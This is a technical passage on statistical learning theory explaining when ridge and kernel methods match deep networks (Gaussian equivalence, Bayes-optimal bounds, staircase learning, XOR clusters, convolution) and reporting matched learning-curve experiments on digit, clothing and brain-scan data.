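The learner in this set-up knows far more than a real analyst would: the number of layers, their widths, the activations and the distribution of the weights, but not the values of the weights. It predicts by averaging over all possible networks in proportion to their probability given the training examples. Its error is the Bayes-optimal error.

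### From a curve to a line plus noise

For a single hidden unit, the weighted sum z = w·x/√d is a standard normal number across patients. The unit's output splits into two parts,

σ(z) = κz + r(z),

where κ is the average of zσ(z). The straight line κz is the one that fits the activation best, and r(z) is the remainder. The remainder has no correlation with z, and its variance is the average of σ(z)² minus κ².

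The straight parts of all the units add up to one linear function, κθ·x/√d, where θ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ/√k. The 100 million weights affect this function only through the 10,000 entries of θ.

The remainders don't combine in this way. Any two hidden units have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, so with 10,000 inputs their weighted sums have a correlation of about 0.01. The remainder of an odd activation begins with a cubic term, so the correlation between two remainders is only about 0.01³, or one in a million. The network's output contains a sum of 10,000 of these small, almost unrelated terms, which is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

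The nonlinear part of the rule acts as noise because the training examples give almost no information about it, even though a patient measured twice would get the same value both times. The rule's value for one patient helps predict its value for another only if their readings are similar, and for two unrelated patients the similarity x·x′/d is typically about 0.01. Across all possible networks, the linear parts at these two patients have a correlation of about 0.01, and the cubic parts about one in a million. Since a correlation of c accounts for a share c² of the variance, 100 patients can account for at most about 1% of the linear part and less than a hundred-millionth of the cubic part.

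Up to constant factors, the shares are n/d for linear terms, n/d² for squares and products of two inputs, and n/d³ for cubic terms. If n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, every share except the linear one goes to zero.

A learner could avoid this by learning the individual hidden units, but that takes a number of examples proportional to d², roughly as many as there are weights. Cui and colleagues conjecture that at a fixed n/d, the hidden units of a network inferred from the examples have almost no overlap with the true ones, so the learner gets only an estimate of θ.

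Gaussian equivalence means replacing a layer with a linear map plus Gaussian noise. Earlier proofs covered random weights independent of the training data, but a learner's weights depend on that data. Cui and colleagues used a property of Bayes' rule to handle this dependence. If the learner picks a network at random according to how plausible it is given the examples, that network has the same distribution as the true one. Its weights therefore look like independent Gaussian numbers, as the true network's do, and the replacement should still work.

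Deeper networks repeat the step. The outputs of the first layer are a linear function of x plus noise, the second layer applies another linear map and adds its own noise, and so on. Since a chain of linear maps is itself linear, the whole network reduces to

y = √ρ · (θ·x)/√d + √ε · noise.

When all weights have variance 1, ρ is the product of the layers' κ² values. The noise variance ε is the sum of the layers' remainders, after later layers have rescaled them, plus any noise in the labels.

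### Erf and sign networks

The error function, erf, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For one hidden layer with erf activation, unit variances and no label noise, κ² is 4/(3π) = 0.424 and the total variance of y is 0.465. Then ρ = 0.424 and ε = 0.040, so the linear part accounts for about 91% of the variance. If the activation instead outputs only the sign of its weighted sum, κ² is 2/π = 0.637 and the total variance is 1, so the linear part accounts for only about 64%.

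Once the rule has this linear form, the best method is easy to identify. The weights to be estimated are Gaussian with variance ρ, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The most plausible weights are then those that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ/√d)² + (ε/ρ) Σⱼ wⱼ²,

which is ridge regression with a penalty of ε/ρ. This is about 0.57 for the sign network and 0.09 for the erf network. Without the division by √d the penalty is d times as large, or about 5,700 for a sign network at the hospital. The best penalty does not depend on the number of examples, unlike the best penalties for data with outliers.

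The lowest possible squared error, as a share of the variance of y, follows from the same equivalence:

| n/d | Erf network | Sign network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 32.7% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| Limit for large n/d | 8.6% | 36.3% |

The labels in these examples contain no noise, so a learner that knew the weights would make no errors. But even with ten examples per input dimension, the best existing method fails to predict 40% of the variation in the sign network's output.

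Classification shows the same plateau. If the diagnosis is the sign of y, the best method's error levels off at arccos(√(ρ/(ρ+ε)))/π, which is 9.5% for the erf network and 20.6% for the sign network. At the hospital's n/d of 0.01, the shape of the true rule barely affects the lowest possible error, which is about 47.7% for the erf network and 48.4% for the sign network, compared with 47.5% for a purely linear rule.

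Adding layers to the rule makes it harder to learn and gives a deep learner nothing more to use. Each layer of sign units multiplies the linear share by 0.64, so the share is 41% with two hidden layers and 26% with three. In erf networks, adding a second hidden layer lowers the share only from 91% to 88%, because that layer's inputs are smaller and stay in the nearly linear middle of the erf curve.

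### Simulations

Cui and colleagues tested the formulas on networks with 500 inputs, 700 units per hidden layer and the activation tanh(2z), another S-shaped curve. In regression, simulated ridge fits with the best penalty matched the Bayes-optimal curve. In a separate test with 1,000 inputs and a different activation, they approximated the ideal learner directly by sampling networks according to how plausible they were given the examples. The resulting error also agreed with the formula.

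They then trained larger networks, with 1,500 units per hidden layer, on the same regression data by gradient descent, and none beat the bound. No method can beat a correct bound on average, so this mainly checks that the formula is right at 500 inputs. The gap between the networks and the bound is less informative, because the networks were trained with one learning rate and one weight-decay setting, while the ridge penalty was optimal.

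For classification, the true rule had two hidden layers. Logistic regression at its best penalty came within about 0.01 percentage points of the Bayes-optimal error, and ridge within about 0.1. Ridge did much worse than logistic regression when a noiseless linear rule set the labels and n/d was large. The gap is probably smaller here because the remainders blur the boundary, so examples close to it are no longer especially informative. A three-layer network trained on these data again had an error above the bound.

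Kernel regression with an optimal penalty also reached the Bayes-optimal error. The nonlinear part of a kernel acts as a hidden ridge penalty equal to its remainder variance divided by κ². For a kernel built from sign units, this hidden penalty is 0.57. If the labels come from an erf network, the optimal total penalty is only 0.09, so the kernel already regularises too much and its best explicit penalty is negative, about −0.30. Cui and colleagues also found a negative optimal penalty, about −0.24, with a tanh(2z) network.

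A network with a frozen random hidden layer and trained output weights did worse than ridge, even at its best penalty. The effective rule is linear in the original inputs, which a random layer of limited width distorts. The disadvantage disappears as the layer becomes infinitely wide and the method becomes a kernel method.

### The proof

Cui and colleagues based their calculation on the replica method and on conjectures about Gaussian equivalence. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) proved their central claim by showing that a network with L hidden layers has the same optimal error, in the limit, as a suitably adjusted network with L − 1, and repeating the step until no hidden layers remained.

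The proof removes a layer by gradually changing how the labels are produced, from the full network to a network whose last hidden layer is replaced by a linear map plus noise. Over this change, the difference in how much information the training set carries about the weights, divided by the number of examples, goes to zero. The optimal error follows from this information, so the difference in optimal error also goes to zero.

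The difference in information per example is at most of the order of

(1 + √(n/m) + n/m) / √m,

where m is the size of the smallest layer, counting the inputs as a layer. It vanishes whenever n grows more slowly than m^1.5, so if all the layers are of similar size, the equivalence extends somewhat beyond n proportional to d. For d = 10,000, d^1.5 is a million, but the bound contains unknown constants, so a million examples is not a threshold for any particular data set.

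The theorem requires both the activation and the function that turns the network's output into a label to be odd and smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. It also requires the inputs to be independent standard Gaussian numbers. An erf activation qualifies, but a sign activation does not because it jumps at zero. A yes-or-no diagnosis is excluded for the same reason, since it is the sign of an output. The evidence for those two cases is still the non-rigorous calculation and the simulations. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by similar non-rigorous methods for a broader range of activations, including ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones.

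The two optimal errors in the theorem are also for different data sets, one labelled by the deep network and one by the noisy linear rule, so the theorem alone does not give ridge's error when a deep network sets the labels. The ridge formula of Cui and colleagues does, and for some settings they point to a separate derivation that gives the formula stronger support.

Camilli and colleagues conclude that n has to grow much faster than d for learners to do better than a linear model here. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) find that hidden units then become learnable one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the output.

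### Kernels and lazily trained networks

Kernel methods reduce to linear models because of the form of the kernel, a similarity score for each pair of patients. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the new patient's scores with the training patients, so it never has to write out its expanded inputs. For instance, the kernel (x·x′/d + 0.1)² corresponds to an expansion containing all the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products.

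Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, used this kernel in an experiment with 2,000 independent Gaussian inputs. If u stands for x·x′/d, the kernel equals

0.01 + 0.2u + u².

For two different examples, u is about 0.02 in size, so the linear term is about 0.004 and the squared term about 0.0005. The squared term's random fluctuations are too small to matter, even across the whole table of scores. When an example is compared with itself, u is about 1 and the squared term adds 1. The table is therefore almost the same as for a linear model, except for an extra 1 in each diagonal entry, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty.

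With these numbers, the kernel method with a penalty of 0.1 gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a penalty of 2,000 × 1.1/0.2 = 11,000. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues proved that, for a large class of kernels, the two methods' predictions for a new example become identical in the limit as n and d grow with n/d fixed.

In the experiment, the true function was also drawn at random from the family that this kernel describes. About 83% of such a function's variance comes from squares and products of inputs, yet the linear model matched the kernel method, and both came very close to the lowest possible error. A second theorem shows that a suitably penalised linear model reaches the Bayes-optimal error when the true function is a random draw from such a family.

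The results also apply to some neural networks. When a network is extremely wide, its weights may barely move during training, which is known as lazy training, and the network then acts as a kernel method. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues generated labels with a ReLU network that had 1,500 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 20,000 units on these labels and compared it with the matching kernel method and linear model. The kernel and linear models had almost identical test errors at every n. The network's errors were close to theirs, and matched them when there were few examples.

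Early stopping cannot help a lazily trained network in this setting either, because they proved that the kernel model has a linear counterpart after every step of gradient descent.

### What the data would have to look like

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues see the result as showing the limits of the data model, not as evidence that neural networks are no better than linear models. The data model assumes that the inputs are mixtures of d independent quantities and vary in every direction, so the examples spread over the whole d-dimensional space. Since nonlinear models do better in many applications, the researchers argue that theory needs more complex models of the data.

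They supported this reading with a counterexample. The inputs had 2,000 variables and came from two groups, each confined to its own 200-dimensional subspace, so all the data lay in 400 dimensions. The kernel method came close to the lowest possible error, and the linear model did worse. Two examples from the same group have a similarity of about 0.07, relative to their size, instead of the 0.02 they would have if the inputs filled all 2,000 dimensions. The information one example gives about the squares and products of the other's variables grows with the fourth power of the similarity, so it is about 100 times as large. Whether n counts as small therefore depends on the effective dimension, not on the number of input variables.

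The result also depends on the true rule. If the rule is a network with a small, fixed number of hidden units, the sum of remainders is no longer Gaussian and the learner has only a few weight vectors to find. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues note that earlier analyses found nonlinear models winning by a wide margin in this case, even with n proportional to d. A random network with thousands of equally important units is in this sense one of the hardest nonlinear rules to learn. The linear result is best read as applying to rules with no simpler structure for a learner to find.

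Gaussian equivalence can also fail because the inputs are not Gaussian. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, built each input from many independent factors, a few of which differ between the two classes. A linear classifier performs as it would on Gaussian data with the same class averages and correlations if and only if those few factors are Gaussian within each class, however the other factors are distributed.

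In one simulation with 800 examples and 200 inputs, the main informative factor was 2.5 or 0.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so its sign identified the class perfectly. On Gaussian data with the same averages and variances, the sign would be wrong 6.7% of the time. Logistic regression beat the squared loss on the original data, even when the squared loss had its best penalty, but not on the Gaussian data. A classifier trained with the squared loss depends on the data only through averages and correlations, so it cannot adapt to the factor's non-Gaussian distribution.

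Their comparison involved only linear classifiers, but a small change to the setup shows how a nonlinear one could do better. If the class averages were 0.5 and −0.5, the factor would take the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which would belong to alternating classes. The best single cut-off would misclassify 25% of new examples, whereas a rule with three cut-offs would make no mistakes once there is enough data to identify which factor matters.

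Gaussian classes can also need a curved boundary, like the two clusters with different noise variances. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) studies classes with equal averages but different correlations between the inputs, where a network without curved activations cannot approximate the best rule at any depth. Its experiments with quadratic networks used 1,000 or more examples per input variable, so they give little evidence about scarce data.

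The failure most relevant to wide data occurs when the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the label depends on that direction. Suppose the share of immune cells accounts for most of the differences between the hospital's tissue samples, and the disease is common when this share is very low or very high. A linear rule can't represent this pattern, but a nonlinear rule needs only to find the dominant direction, which can be estimated fairly accurately from 100 patients, and place two cut-offs along it.

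In *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features*, Demir and Doğan (2024) worked out when a network with a frozen random hidden layer behaves like a linear model. With 400 input dimensions and no dominant direction, a typical hidden unit's weighted sum has a correlation of about 0.05 with the quantity that determines the label. The square and higher powers of this correlation are too small to help, so only the linear part of the activation is useful. If one direction has 20 units of additional variance and also determines the label, the correlation rises to about 0.22, and the curved part of the activation starts to contribute.

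Both conditions were necessary in their simulations. With the additional variance, nonlinear and linear activations had nearly the same error until the alignment between the two directions (0 for perpendicular, 1 for identical) exceeded about 0.3, and the nonlinear ones were clearly better above 0.6. With perfect alignment, the gap appeared only once the additional variance exceeded about 11. The activation also had to suit the rule. When the true rule was a ReLU curve, ReLU units did better than linear ones, but tanh units, which have no quadratic part, did not.

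Demir and Doğan then compared the random-feature network with its linear equivalent on photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They used 4,000 examples with 3,072 inputs each, so n/d was about 1.3. They varied the strength of the link between images and labels by blending the true labels with random ones. As the link grew stronger, the network moved further from its linear equivalent. Adding Gaussian noise to the images made the two agree when the link was weak, but a gap still opened as the link grew stronger. On real images, then, a fixed n/d near 1 does not guarantee that a nonlinear model behaves like a linear one. The experiment used a frozen hidden layer, so it does not show how much more a fully trained network would gain.

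A similar problem appears when n and the number of random features are both proportional to d². *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the standard Gaussian replacement then gives wrong predictions if the label depends on only a few directions in the data. It proposes keeping a small non-Gaussian part for those directions and treating everything else as Gaussian.

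## When theory lets nonlinear models win

Ridge regression does as well as any other method on labels from a deep random network only when the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension d, the network has thousands of hidden units of similar importance, and the learner treats every direction in the input space alike. If any of these conditions fails, a nonlinear model can win.

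### The polynomial ladder

On inputs of dimension d, a kernel method needs about d examples to learn the linear part of a rule, d² to learn the quadratic part (squares and pairwise products), and d³ to learn the cubic part. With n examples, too few to learn the quadratic and cubic parts fully, the method learns only about n/d² of the quadratic part and n/d³ of the cubic part.

A linear function of 1,000 inputs has 1,000 coefficients. Squares and pairwise products add 500,500 more, and cubic terms add about 167 million. The kernel method therefore needs roughly a thousand examples to learn the linear part, a million for the quadratic part and a billion for the cubic part. How much each part helps depends on the rule that generates the labels. The table gives the share of variance that remains unexplained when that rule is a random network with one wide hidden layer of ReLU or sign units.

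| Examples (d = 1,000) | Terms learned | ReLU network | Sign network |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10³ | linear | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| about 10⁶ | also squares and pairwise products | 3.3% | 36.3% |
| about 10⁹ | also cubic | 3.3% | 25.7% |

If the diagnosis is whether the ReLU network's output is above or below its average, the second step cuts the error rate from about 17% to 6%. The sign network has no quadratic part, so the kernel method does not improve on it between a thousand and a million examples. An analyst with 100,000 examples, or 100 per input variable, could easily mistake the rule for a linear one plus noise.

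Ghorbani and colleagues proved a version of this ladder for inputs spread evenly over spheres. With enough data, kernel regression can drive its error to zero only if the rule is a polynomial of degree at most log n / log d. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, showed that a similar limit holds for many other input distributions. Their result covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of two examples and their dot product. These include the kernels of fully connected networks of any depth trained lazily, so adding layers does not help a network whose weights barely move. Their limit is looser, though. With n = d², it allows degree four on a sphere and degree eight in general, compared with degree two in Ghorbani and colleagues' result.

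They also fitted 100 noise-free examples of a sine wave that depended on a single input. As they added irrelevant inputs, the fitted curve flattened into a straight line.

Their version of the ladder replaces d with an effective dimension, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance in the strongest direction. In the earlier example, the amount of tissue in a sample gives one direction a variance of 1,000, while the other 9,999 have a variance of 1, so the effective dimension is about 11. With 1,000 patients, their limit rises from degree one to degree five on a sphere, and from degree two to degree ten in general. These are only upper limits, and the kernel method might learn a curve along the tissue direction but would still be unable to learn products of two ordinary genes.

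*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short counting argument that applies to every kernel. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of two unknown inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the products of any two different pairs are uncorrelated, so the products behave like 499,500 perpendicular directions in a space of functions.

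A kernel method's predictions are weighted sums of n similarity scores, so the rules it can produce lie in an n-dimensional space. Averaged over the 499,500 possible products of two inputs, that space can capture at most n/499,500 of a product's variance. To get the squared error below 10% for every pair, the method therefore needs at least about 450,000 examples, and for products of three inputs it needs about 150 million. These bounds hold even if the analyst chooses which inputs to label, as long as the choice is made before seeing any labels.

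The argument fails for methods that use the labels to choose the functions they combine. A network that trains its hidden layer does this, and so does the lasso when an analyst gives it a list of products of input variables.

### Networks with about d² examples

Cui and colleagues expected that with about d² examples, roughly one per weight, a learner could work out a random network's hidden units, which would reduce the lowest possible error to zero. At that sample size n is no longer proportional to d, so the Gaussian equivalence that made the rule look linear fails.

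They tested this on target networks with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units, or 620 weights. Trained on the order of d² = 900 examples, a network with 30 hidden units had a squared error of about 0.00001. A tuned kernel method's error was about 1,000 times as large, and ridge's was larger still. The kernel's error is about what the ladder predicts, because for a ReLU target with weights of variance 1, the part that no quadratic function can capture has a variance of about 0.011.

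This was an easy test for the network because the labels had no noise and the learner had the same form as the target. The network also predicted a number instead of a class.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, calculated the Bayes-optimal error for random networks of this kind at any ratio n/d². Their replica calculation agreed closely with simulations, but it is not a proof.

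They found a sudden change in how the ideal learner improves. Below a critical number of examples, it has learned the linear part of the target and gradually improves its estimate of the quadratic part. It treats the rest as noise, and its hidden units do not align with the target's. Above the critical number, its units start to align, so it can also use the higher-order terms, and its error falls faster.

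In one ReLU setting, with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and slightly noisy labels, the transition came at n/d² ≈ 5.54, or about 125,000 examples (830 per input and 11 per weight). A hospital that measures 10,000 genes would need 554 million patients to reach the same ratio. A bank with 100,000 loans and 20 facts about each borrower has an n/d² of 250, far above 5.54, but 20 inputs are too few to trust formulas derived for large d.

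If the target's activation has no quadratic part, as with tanh, the ideal learner's error stays flat until the transition. It matches the error a linear model reaches when n is much larger than d. More data can therefore appear useless until n is several times d².

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to deeper targets. The learner first aligns with the target's hidden units that have the largest output weights. If the output weights take only a few values, the units align in groups, and the error drops as each group aligns. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer aligns before the second. Deeper targets also need more examples.

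In practice, training may never find the better solution. Barbier and colleagues tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks according to how plausible they are given the data, and Adam, a standard optimiser for deep networks. Starting from random weights, both quickly reached a plateau. For targets with equal output weights, the number of steps needed to leave it grew exponentially with d. The sampler found the better solution at once when it started from the target's own weights, which an analyst wouldn't know. The tests were inconclusive for targets whose output weights vary continuously.

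With ReLU units, Adam plateaued at twice the lowest error that a learner can reach without alignment. Widening the trained network lowered the error. When the target had 100 hidden units, a trained network with 500 behaved like the average of five separately sampled networks, which brings the error down to about 1.2 times that minimum, but it still did not reach the aligned solution.

This is consistent with the success of Cui and colleagues. Their target had only 30 inputs, continuously varying output weights and no label noise, and a quantity that grows exponentially with d can still be small at d = 30. But because of that growth, their result may not carry over to networks with hundreds of inputs.

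### Rules that depend on a few inputs

A network can win with far fewer than d² examples if the rule involves only a few of the inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied inputs that are +1 or −1 at random and rules such as

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose a rule depends on only three of the d inputs, and the learner doesn't know which three. For one such rule, any linear method on a fixed set of features, including every kernel method, needs on the order of d³ examples. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, provably needs only on the order of d. With 1,000 inputs, that is a constant times a thousand examples instead of a constant times a billion.

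The network finds the inputs one at a time. Consider a hidden unit with activation σ and small starting weights w. Early in training, the weight on input i grows in proportion to the average of y·σ′(w·x)·xᵢ, where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Expanding the slope around zero gives

σ′(0)·avg(y xᵢ) + σ″(0)·Σⱼ wⱼ·avg(y xᵢxⱼ) + …

The first average is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input, so the unit's weight on x₁ grows first. The second term contains w₁·avg(y x₁x₂), which equals w₁, so the weight on x₂ grows once w₁ has grown. The next term contains w₁w₂·avg(y x₁x₂x₃), which then makes the weight on x₃ grow, so each product in the rule helps the network find the next input.

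The rule y = x₁x₂x₃ has no such first step. Both averages above are zero for all inputs, and the first useful term is a product of two starting weights. With 1,000 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.03, so this term is about 0.001. Abbe and colleagues proved that, under the training conditions they studied, the network cannot learn this rule from a number of examples proportional to d.

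The network can learn a rule only if the rule's products can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. This condition is almost sufficient, but the network still can't learn some symmetric rules that satisfy it, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. The weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal throughout training, so the network can't learn which of them goes with x₃. These exceptions are rare, since almost any small change to the coefficients removes the symmetry.

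Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised this condition with a measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds at once, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a network trained on a fresh example at each step needs about d^(k−1) examples for a leap of k, or about d if k = 1. For rules with four relevant inputs, this gives the following, ignoring logarithmic factors.

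| Rule | Kernel methods | Network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | d⁴ | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | d⁴ | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | d⁴ | d |

They proved a version of the conjecture for a class of rules with Gaussian inputs. Their proof is for a procedure that, unlike ordinary training, trains the two layers one after the other and limits the size of the weights.

The test error can stay flat for a long time before the network learns the next group of inputs. In an experiment by Abbe and colleagues with d = 100 inputs and a rule involving 14 of them, the error fell in sudden drops. The network learned x₁ after roughly d training steps, and the next product, which adds four inputs, after roughly d³. Someone who stopped training on the first plateau would wrongly conclude that only x₁ mattered.

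These are regression results, and the advantage can be smaller in classification. If the diagnosis is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the linear score x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5 classifies seven of the eight possible cases correctly, so even with unlimited data, a network could beat the best linear classifier by at most 12.5 percentage points.

Methods other than networks can also exploit a small number of relevant inputs. Suppose the label is the product of two among 1,000 inputs. A kernel method needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and a network needs on the order of a thousand. But an analyst who suspects that a single pair matters could check all 499,500 pairs. With 26 examples, the chance that any wrong pair fits every label is below 1%. The lasso applied to a list of products uses the same idea, so the network's advantage here is over ridge and kernel methods, not over every method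 that adds up weighted terms.

### Clusters arranged like XOR

Searching through pairs of genes does not help if each relevant quantity is a mixture of thousands of genes. Suppose a disease occurs when the share of immune cells and the rate of cell division are both high or both low, but not when only one is high. Programmers call this kind of pattern XOR, for "exclusive or".

Suppose the two quantities correspond to two perpendicular directions among the 10,000 genes. In units of the noise, each patient's value along each direction is centred at 2 or −2. The patients form four clusters, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) for one diagnosis and at (2, −2) and (−2, 2) for the other. The average for each diagnosis is zero in both directions, so ridge learns zero weights and does no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. The best linear classifier, which cuts off one of the four clusters,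 is wrong about 30% of the time. The oracle uses the sign of the product of the two values and has an error of 4.4%.

A quadratic kernel method scores a new patient by summing the squared dot products with the training patients, adding those with one diagnosis and subtracting those with the other. When this sum is divided by n, the true pattern contributes about 32, and chance similarities add noise with a standard deviation of √2·d/√n. With 10,000 patients, the noise is about 141, so the error is about 41%. Reducing the noise to 32 takes about 195,000 patients, and that number grows with d².

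A method that looks for a few important directions does much better. Patients with the first diagnosis vary much more along the line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2) than in any other direction, with a variance of 9 instead of 1. The direction of greatest variance among these patients is therefore an estimate of that line. If γ is the number of inputs per patient in the class, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true lines is approximately

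(1 − γ/64) / (1 + γ/8),

where 8 is the extra variance along the line and 64 is its square. The same calculation gives a line for the other diagnosis. A new patient then gets the diagnosis whose line has the larger projection, ignoring its sign.

| Patients (d = 10,000) | Ridge | Quadratic kernel | Two estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 47% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 41% | 7.5% |
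| 100,000 | 50% | 27% | 4.7% |

The squared cosine is zero when γ exceeds 64, which happens with fewer than about 313 patients. The hospital's 100 patients are therefore too few for this method, but it can work with far fewer than d examples.

A network with four ReLU units can represent the same rule, with one pair of units computing the absolute value of the projection on each line. It still has to find the lines by gradient descent. The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues suggests that about d examples would be enough, since the product of two inputs has a leap of 2, but their proof does not cover clusters.

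The linear results do not apply to these clusters because the label depends on two directions in which the inputs vary unusually strongly.

### Patterns that can appear anywhere

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image or recording. Each hidden unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every input. Convolution is based on the assumption that a useful pattern can appear in more than one place. If the assumption is right, it can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs.

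Suppose a heart monitor records 1,000 time points with noise of variance 1. Each recording contains a ten-point blip in one of 100 non-overlapping positions, chosen at random. The blip points up for one diagnosis and down for the other, and the squares of its ten values add up to 25. The best linear classifier applies the same ten-weight filter at all 100 positions and adds up the responses, so it picks up the noise from the 99 positions with no blip. Its error is 31% even with unlimited data. A convolutional network can apply the same filter but use only the sign of the strongest response, which gives an error of about 1%.

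The shared filter is also easier to learn. To estimate the blip's shape, we can multiply each recording by its diagnosis, coded as +1 or −1, add up the 100 positions, and average over n recordings. Each of the ten estimated values then has noise with standard deviation 10/√n. With 1,000 recordings, or one per input dimension, the noise is 0.32, while a typical value of the blip is 1.6. The estimated filter is close enough to the true one that the error stays near 1%.

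If each position has its own ten weights, about one recording in 100 contains a blip at that position. The same averaging procedure then needs 100,000 recordings to estimate each filter equally well. Sharing the weights reduces the number of recordings needed by a factor of 100, the number of positions.

A fully connected network with random starting weights has no information about which time points are neighbours. Shuffling the 1,000 time points in the same way in every recording would not change its average error, but a convolutional network would do much worse because each blip would be scattered across the recording. The columns of a gene activity table have no natural order, so sharing weights between neighbouring columns would usually make no sense.

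The result that ridge is optimal assumes a fully connected target with independent random weights. A target that applies the same rule at every position breaks this assumption because its weights repeat. Barbier and colleagues also point out that convolutional networks can learn more informative features than fully connected ones when n is only proportional to the network's width.

### What theory cannot predict for real data

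Predicting a crossover point from these results requires knowing how much of the true rule is linear, how many directions it depends on and how strongly the inputs vary along them. These are hard to estimate from the training examples when n is small. A flat learning curve could mean either that the remaining error is irreducible or that the network is on a plateau that more examples or longer training would end.

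The ladder is hard to apply to the MNIST digits because their pixels are strongly correlated, which makes the effective dimension much smaller than the number of pixels, d. With 60,000 training images, log n / log d is about 1.65, which taken literally would limit kernel methods to the linear part of the rule. Using the smaller effective dimension raises the limit, but it is still only an upper bound and can't predict how well a method will do.

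Barbier and colleagues tested their formulas on MNIST images reduced to 144 pixels. The formulas matched the simulations well except when data were scarce (small n/d²), which is where the choice between a linear and a deep classifier is hardest. The team attributes the mismatch to a few directions in which the images vary far more than in the rest, which their theory ignores. The labels came from a random network instead of the digits themselves, so the test supports the theory's treatment of realistic inputs but not its assumptions about how real labels depend on those inputs.

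## Matched learning curves on digits, clothing and brain scans

Theory cannot predict the crossover point for real data, so researchers have to measure it. Comparing accuracies from separate publications doesn't work, because studies of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2025) describes one team that diagnosed autism from the brain scans of 80 people with 79% accuracy, and another that ran a similar analysis on 964 people from 16 sites and got 60%. The larger group was more varied, so the lower accuracy probably doesn't mean that the extra people made the method worse. A fair comparison draws every training set from the same pool and gives every method the same examples at each size.

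Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, compared nine classifiers. The linear ones were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. The kernel models were support vector machines with Gaussian, polynomial and sigmoid kernels. The deep models were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 800 units and two small convolutional networks.

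The training sets had 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. At each size the team made 20 random splits, each with another 650 examples for tuning and 650 for the final test. They retuned the linear and kernel methods for every split. Networks take far longer to train, so the team tuned only the strength of their L2 penalty.

### Digits and clothing

The team started with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (784 pixels per image), this time sorting the images into all ten digits or all ten kinds of clothing. Logistic regression and the Gaussian kernel had these accuracies:

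| Training images | Digits, logistic regression | Digits, Gaussian kernel | Clothing, logistic regression | Clothing, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| 8,000 | 89.8% | 93.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

With 100 images, the two methods were within a point of each other, less than the variation between splits. On digits, even the weakest kernel method beat the strongest linear one from about 1,000 images (n/d = 1.3). On clothing, this took 4,000 images (n/d = 5). The two data sets have the same d, so the fourfold difference must come from the images and their labels.

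The kernel methods had no real disadvantage at small n, unlike the complex model in a textbook crossover. Tuning explains this. The Gaussian kernel scores two images as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), and for a very small γ this is approximately

1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖x′‖² + 2γ x·x′.

In a support vector machine, the first three terms cancel or merge into the threshold, which leaves a linear classifier. A kernel method with a well-chosen γ can therefore behave like a linear one when data are scarce and become more curved as examples accumulate, so the learning curves start together and then separate instead of crossing.

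The convolutional networks did best. With 8,000 digits, the better one reached 98.6% accuracy, against 95.6% for the best kernel method. On clothing it reached 89.1%. Schulz and colleagues report 85.6% for the best kernel method there, although their figures for the Gaussian kernel add up to 86.4%. The fully connected network beat every linear classifier but not the best kernel method, so much of the convolutional networks' lead probably came from sharing weights across positions.

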